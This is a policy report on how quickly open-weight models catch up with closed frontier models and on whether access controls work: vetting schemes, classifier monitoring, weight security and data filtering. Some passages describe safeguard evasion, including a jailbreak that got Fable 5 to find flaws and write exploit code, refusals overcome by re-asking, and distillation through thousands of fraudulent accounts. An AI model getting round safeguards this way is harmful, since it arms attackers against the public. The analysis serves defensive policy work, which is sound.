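Restricting a model keeps its abilities from outsiders only until somebody publishes another model that can do the same things. The capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight or small model reaching it. Most recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. If these estimates are right, attackers who are kept from the newest closed model can download something similar in less than a year. This is the main argument against treating access as the key variable, although the estimates have real problems.

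### Why a given ability gets cheaper

Although the most capable model gets more expensive to train every year, the cost of matching the previous year's best model falls. One reason is that better algorithms achieve more with the same computation. Many recent models, for example, are divided into many sections and use only a few of them to process each word. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time.

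Better data also helps smaller models catch up. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 15 billion parameters, largely on exercises that other models had written. In December 2024 it scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o, which Microsoft had used to write some of the exercises, scored 49%, according to scores Epoch AI collected.

Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. The developer pays for the extra training once, and everyone who later runs the model saves money because it is small.

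Chips improve more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's best gaming card could hold a model of about 27 billion parameters in one generation and about 40 billion in the next, with each weight rounded to about half a byte.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised it in 2015. In their version, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible answer. If the teacher rates a photograph 90% dog, 9% wolf and 1% cat, the student learns more from those numbers than from the label "dog".

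A developer with only API access to the teacher model usually sees the text it writes but not its token probabilities. The developer has the teacher write worked solutions to many problems, discards the wrong ones and trains the student model to reproduce the rest. This training takes little compute because the student copies good reasoning instead of finding it by trial and error.

Training a small model on a larger model's outputs can improve it substantially. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version that scored 62% after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its much larger R1 model. A team from Stanford and elsewhere also built on Qwen2.5 32B, using only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, and its s1-32B scored about 60%. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 chips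 and cost perhaps a few tens of dollars, but only because Alibaba had already paid to train the underlying model.

A small model trained on a larger model's answers can appear to have learned more than it has. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style much better than its factual accuracy. Later models trained on worked reasoning did better, though a good score on science questions is still weak evidence that a model can finish a long task.

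### How fast the cost falls

If the cost of an ability falls by a constant factor *f* each year, then:

**cost after *t* years = starting cost / *f*ᵗ**

If costs fall by a factor of three each year, an ability that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.2 million in four years and about $137,000 in six.

The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: five to 14 months), a 2.8-fold yearly fall. The table applies these rates to the $100 million ability. Its last row also assumes that chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year, roughly the historical pace.

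| Assumed rate | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threefold yearly fall | $11 million | $1.2 million | $137,000 |
| Compute halves every 14 months | $30 million | $9.3 million | $2.8 million |
| Compute halves every 8 months | $12.5 million | $1.6 million | $195,000 |
| Compute halves every 5 months | $3.6 million | $129,000 | $4,600 |
| Every 8 months, plus cheaper chips | $7.4 million | $547,000 | $40,000 |

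After six years, the prices implied by the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of about 600, so no particular dollar figure deserves much trust. Ho's team measured how well models predict text, and a dangerous ability could get cheaper at a different rate. But even at the slowest rate, many companies could afford the price after six years.

More recent models suggest that the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling faster. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142 with about 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP. Ten months later, the open-weight GLM-4.7 scored 145 with about 4.4×10²⁴, less than a seventh as much. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 within seven months on about an eighty-fifth of the compute, and stayed below the EU's threshold. This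 second pair exaggerates the trend because Grok 4 used far more compute than other models of similar ability. Two hand-picked pairs are also weak evidence, and the estimates leave out the compute that went into any teacher model.

Most attackers will never train a model, so the price of running one matters more to them. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from a team at MIT, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the $443,000 bill for running a hundred agents for a month would fall to between $44,000 and $89,000 after one year, and to between $4,000 and $18,000 after two.

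### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner illustrates the policy consequence with a chart. A rising line shows the cost of training the best model at each date. Other lines start on it and fall steeply, each showing the cost of matching a model that was once the best. A government that wants to know how close developers are to human-level AI has a frontier target, so it can follow the rising line and watch only a few huge projects. A fixed-capability target, such as keeping novices from attacking a power grid, requires following one of the falling lines, where the number of possible developers grows every year.

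Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe the same process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, but emphasise that the leaders benefit too. More efficient training has an "access effect", which lets more people afford a given ability, and a "performance effect", which lets everyone get a better model for the same money. If efficiency triples, a start-up with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $30 million, and a company with $1 billion can train one that used to cost $3 billion. The company still has a hundred times the start-up's effective budget, so greater efficiency doesn't by itself close the gap between them.

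This is why it can be true both that open models are catching up and that the frontier stays ahead. For terrorism, the access effect matters more, because a group needs only a model good enough for its attack. The performance effect helps the public only if leading developers use their better models for defence, or at least to discover dangerous abilities before they spread. Pilz and his co-authors want the biggest developers to test for such abilities and warn others, because those developers will usually find them first.

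### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual measure of the lag is the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model to reach its score. In October 2025 Epoch AI used its capability index to estimate an average lag of three months. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 index points. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 152 in April 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. An estimate for a single model could easily be months off, because the uncertainty in its score can be larger than the average gap between open and closed models. Kimi K2.6's uncertainty interval ran from 148 to 159.

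The index covers open-weight models of any size, and the largest need a server with several expensive chips. Epoch AI therefore also looked at models that fit on one gaming card costing under $2,500. It fitted trend lines to the best of these small models and to the best models of any kind, then measured the average gap between the lines. The small models lagged by 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on a broad knowledge test, 6.3 on a composite index and 12.4 on a ranking based on users' preferences. This lag matters especially for lone attackers, who could run such a model at home without a cloud company knowing. But the calculation assumed fairly short conversations, and a model that writes out long reasoning needs more of the card's memory for that text, which leaves less room for weights.

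Averages across many subjects may not apply to dangerous ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides some of the most detailed evidence on hacking. In July 2026 AISI tested leading open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for hacking.

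The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes ran their own tests, so their agreement makes this result more credible. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. It rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

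The most recent estimates differ somewhat. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag using Epoch AI's hacking index, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Kimi's general score may overstate its hacking ability because its developer, Moonshot, removed cyberattack material from the training data.

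Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its figure is close to the others.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capability index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capability index | 4 months |
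| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 93 and 177 days |

It's unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's newer figure is shorter than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Kimi K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

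Evidence on biology is more limited. Zhang cites OpenAI's own August 2025 test, in which gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge, scoring 1.2 percentage points lower. But producing written answers seems to be the easier part of the problem, since similar models gave novices little help in the laboratory.

### Why the estimates could be wrong in either direction

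Public benchmarks can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can tune a model to the test or accidentally train it on the answers. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Private tests may also cover harder skills, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that estimates of three or four months are low.

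Old tests cause a similar error. Once several models answer nearly everything correctly, the test can no longer separate them, and the lag seems to disappear. A test that is too hard can't separate models either, because they all score near the bottom. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, therefore divided the history into eras and judged early models by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

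Other errors make open models look weaker than they would be for an attacker. AISI didn't tune the open-weight models or their tools for its tests, and it thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. An attacker with the weights could keep improving the setup for months. Refusals would hardly slow the attacker, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and AISI overcame those refusals by asking again.

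The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier when it is released, and the next one appears four months later, the lag reaches eight months just before that next release, even though open development has not slowed. An average lag hides this variation, so people planning defences should look at the shortest lag, because an attacker can wait for the next release.

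If progress speeds up, open models can fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stays the same. Mozilla calculated that the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag means tasks 2.3 times as long.

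### The small-model test on Mythos Preview's findings

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. This seemed to show that the lag in finding software flaws was close to zero. Fort founded AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws, so he had a commercial reason to argue that customers didn't need Mythos Preview.

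Fort isolated the code relevant to two flaws that Anthropic had publicised and asked eight models to look for security problems in it. All eight found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was 27 years old and much subtler, and only gpt-oss-120b explained it completely. Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well, reported that the OpenBSD code was secure.

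Fort also gave more than 25 models a harmless piece of code that looked dangerous. Some small models correctly judged it safe, while many larger ones didn't. gpt-oss-120b, which had done especially well on the OpenBSD test, also got it wrong. He concluded that no model is best at every security task, and that the surrounding system of tools and expertise matters more than the model. His experiments support the first claim well but didn't test the second, because they used no such system.

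Fort helped the small models a great deal by giving them the faulty function, explaining what it did and sometimes hinting at the kind of error to consider. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a whole program and asked it to find vulnerabilities. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Mythos Preview's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw.

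A model needs a very low false-alarm rate before anyone can use it to search a large program. Fort gave six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs, and only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a model that caught all ten but also flagged two-thirds of the sound ones would produce 6,660 false alarms. At half an hour each, one person would need close to two years to check them. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired code closely resembled the faulty version and Fort's prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws.

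Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to Anthropic's method. It gave open-weight and closed models, including Opus 4.6, the right files and a set of tools but no hints. None of them found either flaw. Fort would reply that a good system can narrow the search before a small model sees the code. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way with cheap models, but it didn't claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

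Outsiders could test small models on only a tiny sample of the flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic said at the time that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so it couldn't describe them. Nobody knows how small models would have done on those.

Fort also asked the small models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their reasoning was plausible, but none found Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest step, and nobody tested their suggestions. Fort accepted that exploitation might depend more on frontier models, but that advantage has since narrowed. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. The fixes revealed where the flaws were, which again made the task easier than starting from nothing, but attackers can read them too.

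### How much is the lead worth?

Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed developers keep reaching abilities that open ones lack. This is enough to settle a company's choice of model, but for a government worried about one particular attack, it only determines how long open models will take to gain the abilities that attack requires.

It is uncertain how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview. If they stay six months behind the best closed model, one would match it around October 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws. If open models follow that trend, they would take 13 months and catch up around May 2027. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

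A patient attacker with an open model and a large inference budget might do better than someone making a quick attempt with a closed model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises an experiment in which researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex retry the hacking tasks it had failed, with up to 10 million tokens. Its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is equivalent to about ten months of progress at the paper's reported doubling time of 5.7 months, though some of the gain must come from having another try. The paper also puts the open-weight GLM-5 5.7 months behind the leading models.

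Open models also make large amounts of inference cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so seventy attempts with DeepSeek cost about as much as one with Opus. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls, and AISI couldn't tell whether the stalls came from weak hacking skills or from losing track of a long task. The case that large inference budgets favor the leading models is stronger for tasks where the cheaper model fails every time.

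The lead is most useful if defenders have the better model and act on what they learn from it. A hospital that takes a year to install a fix gets little protection from a six-month lead. Defenders can also benefit from open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

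## Can access be controlled in practice?

Closed models' lead of several months over open ones helps defenders only if companies can keep attackers from using the closed models during that time. Developers try to do this by checking who their customers are, monitoring their requests and guarding the weights against theft. Governments try to control who gets AI chips. Once someone publishes a model's weights, hardly any of this works, and defenders must rely mainly on the developer having removed dangerous material from the training data.

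### Choosing the customers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June the company added about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying for a place.

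The restriction on access to Mythos Preview failed the day the model was announced, when a handful of people in a private online forum got in, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group was still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

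Hypothetical numbers illustrate his point. If 3,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of sharing or losing their access in a year, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 300 people, it is 26%. The Russian-speaking extortionist who tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model was less successful, perhaps for lack of an inside contact. Still, leaked access is much less serious than leaked weights, because the developer can close the account once it notices the leak.

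In October Anthropic began moving the Glasswing partners into a larger, three-tier scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Proof of identity or business registration; a decision in about two days |
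| Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Also staff background checks and evidence of past testing work; about two weeks or longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank payments | Also an in-depth review with the US government; no set time |

An individual applicant must show an identity document such as a passport and may have to take a live selfie. These checks should deter many criminals, since the police could later trace the account to them. The checks do much less against someone with a clean record and a real job. Zhang's hypothetical radicalised researcher, who has access to a university laboratory, would look like an ideal customer under a similar scheme for biology.

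The programme also deals with stolen API keys, which the French-speaking activist used for a whole hacking campaign. Defense Access customers must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they can't use long-lived keys at all. A thief would then have days at most to use a stolen key. Customers must also generally let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme but puts more emphasis on admitting many people. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the scheme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and that those in the highest tiers would get a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work. The company wants objective, increasingly automated checks because it doesn't think anyone should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It admits that it may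 see less of what customers do when they reach its models through another company's platform. The application form for its Daybreak programme, *Request Daybreak Access*, also says that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

These schemes will probably get worse at keeping attackers out as they grow. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. With that many customers, some attackers will get in, and the developer's best hope is to detect them quickly.

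### Watching what customers do

Most people who use a public model never go through a check like this, so the developer has to judge them by their requests. It does this partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who tricks the classifiers slightly will then usually get only harmless material.

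A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic thinks it's probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools (which is close to marginal risk), how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

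Filters make more sense for blocking requests than for punishing people. Suppose a service gets a million security-related requests in a day, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in a hundred is malicious. Customers may put up with the occasional refusal, but a company can't ban thousands of innocent people a day or report them to the police. Before banning or reporting anyone, it needs to see a pattern over many requests, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days.

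Filters and bans also depend on each other. If each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, but only if the attacker can't open another account.

Well-organised users can open large numbers of accounts. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks in which a new account replaces each banned one. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian describes a market in resold access that has survived the introduction of identity checks, and argues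 that a terrorist could plausibly use the same route.

Anthropic caught these companies partly because they sent tens of thousands of similar prompts. A bomber who asks thirty questions over a month leaves no such pattern. Monitoring is therefore likely to work better against hackers, whose agents send thousands of requests, than against lone attackers who want a little advice.

### The order of 12 June

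In June the US government tried a much cruder form of control, though it began the month with a mild one, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the head of the National Security Agency use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it.

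Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, with strong safeguards in the public Fable 5 and fewer in the invitation-only Mythos 5.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the department treated such access as an export and required a licence for it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown about seven hours after the letter arrived.

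The government had learned of a jailbreak, found by Amazon's researchers, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the jailbreak was narrow and that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

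If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others with access to Amazon's report could check the result. Anthropic also says the government's testers at CAISI considered the safeguards extremely strong.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding more often.

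The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, even from hundreds of millions of people. If a terrorist group were exploiting a universal jailbreak, shutting the model down could save lives.

The June shutdown, however, probably did little to stop attackers. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, and criminals had mostly used models of that class. Defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry.

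Nationality was also a poor way to identify dangerous people. The soldier who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas was American, so a ban on foreigners would not have blocked his account. The same ban shut out British security researchers, Anthropic's foreign engineers and Glasswing partners abroad. Many of the people who have misused AI were foreign, including Boko Haram's fighters and the weapons cell in Yemen, but someone using an American's stolen credentials would appear to be American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality, though even perfect controls would not show what a user intended.

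Many critics objected to the process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary, because it followed no formal testing or agreed threshold and used export law for an unintended purpose. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. It was reasonable to suspect an attack, because the government had been fighting the company since February over military use of its models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic, because it had spent months describing its own product as dangerous. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

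### Government influence over new releases

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration cleared a general release on 8 July (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). On 17 July CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which organisations could join Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

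The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. It fears that a president could secretly favour a political party or a friendly company when choosing who gets early access to a model. It accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to the courts.

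The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises nearly the opposite concern, that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. Both complaints may be right. A company like OpenAI has strong reasons to do what the US government asks even without a law, but a developer in Beijing has very few.

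The administration finalised its review framework in early August but didn't publish it. CBS News reported that it was still secret on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Most of what the public knows comes from leaks. Three people familiar with the policy told reporters that it would apply to top models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models.

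*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) gives two possible reasons for the exemption. The administration wants to limit the security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technological race to China, and open models don't yet match the best closed ones. These are the reporters' explanations, since the government hasn't published its own.

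The argument about China has some force, because American developers would bear the delay while Chinese developers could keep publishing models that anyone can download. The argument about capability is weaker, because open models catch up within months. Attackers can therefore still wait for a comparable open model, as critics of access controls have always argued.

The exemption also means that the review covers the models for which mistakes are easiest to correct. If the government misjudges a closed model, it can have the model switched off the same evening, as it did in June. It can stop an open-weight model only in the days before release.

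### Guarding the weights

A closed model can become an open one if a thief copies its weights and publishes them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, is the standard reference on preventing this. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security, each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the level below.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
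|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same state's hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

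Level 3 is the most relevant to non-state actors, although defending against a gang that can spend as much as Conti did might require level 4. To reach these levels, a developer encrypts the weights, reduces the number of people and machines that can access them, and tests its staff and systems with mock attacks.

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves its data centers, a measure Anthropic announced in May 2025. A two-terabyte file takes less than six hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second. The slower rate gives security staff much more time to notice a theft. The limit barely affects ordinary customers, because a model's written answers are tiny compared with its weights.

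RAND's descriptions of attackers may need updating. Nevo and colleagues defined them by people and money, before AI agents could do much of a hacker's work. At the prices in the earlier example, a hundred agents cost about $443,000 for a month, less than half the level 3 attacker's budget. A ten-person gang with that help might be considerably more dangerous than the ten people RAND had in mind. Defenders have agents too, so it isn't obvious which side gains more, but a developer that met level 3 by 2024 standards shouldn't assume it still does.

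Security that stops criminals but not governments could still let a model reach non-state actors. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, since publishing it would also help the state's rivals. But the state could pass the model to a proxy, or have it stolen in turn.

### Chips and rented computers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls affect terrorists only indirectly, and smugglers evade them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

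Distillation offers a way around export controls, but Anthropic sees it as a reason to keep them. It argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, and that some of the progress cited as proof that the controls have failed came from copying American models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of copying, and it doesn't estimate how much of their progress came from Claude. Its argument is plausible for training new models but has little bearing on the spread of models that already exist.

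A developer that can't buy chips may rent them from a cloud company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. Such a rule could work reasonably well for frontier training, which is hard to confuse with other uses of cloud computing.

It would be nearly useless for spotting someone who only runs a model. A server with eight chips can run many large open-weight models. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, the server costs about $17,000 a month, so its user looks like any small software company. The cloud provider can check a name and a payment card but usually doesn't inspect what the customer runs. Someone running a smaller model on a gaming card doesn't need a cloud provider.

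### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Someone who downloads a model can train away its refusals fairly easily, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. If the developer removes that knowledge from the training data, the attacker has to supply it to the model.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which automatic filters had removed text related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

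The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on threat-related text. Although filtering is inexpensive, the models resisted this training well for up to 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 books. Defences that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore does more to stop a novice who doesn't know what to look for than a trained scientist who could give the model the right papers. The evidence is also limited because the models were small and the tests measured knowledge rather than success in a laboratory.

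OpenAI filtered some hazardous material, particularly about biology, out of the training data for gpt-oss-120b. Before the company released the model's weights in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues there took the attacker's role and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they trained it to solve biology problems with the help of a web browser, and how they trained it for hacking on puzzles that involve breaking into systems.

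The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time. Few terrorists or criminals could match OpenAI's skill and computing power, so the experiment was a fair approximation of the worst case in 2025. The result may not hold in later years, because the weights will remain available while the methods for improving them get better. The experiment also didn't compare gpt-oss-120b with an unfiltered version, so it doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

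Hacking ability seems much harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biology. Moonshot left out material about cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

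This is probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A developer can leave papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training data and still sell a good coding assistant, but a model that can repair software will also have learned a good deal about how to break it.

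## Is it better to restrict access or to prepare for its spread?

Developers can keep a closed model from most attackers for some months, but they can do very little to control who uses a model whose weights are public. People draw different conclusions from this. Some want governments to permanently prevent the publication of dangerous models. Others think developers should publish freely because the benefits outweigh the risks. Still others want to delay the spread of dangerous abilities a little and use the time to prepare.

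### The case for lasting restriction

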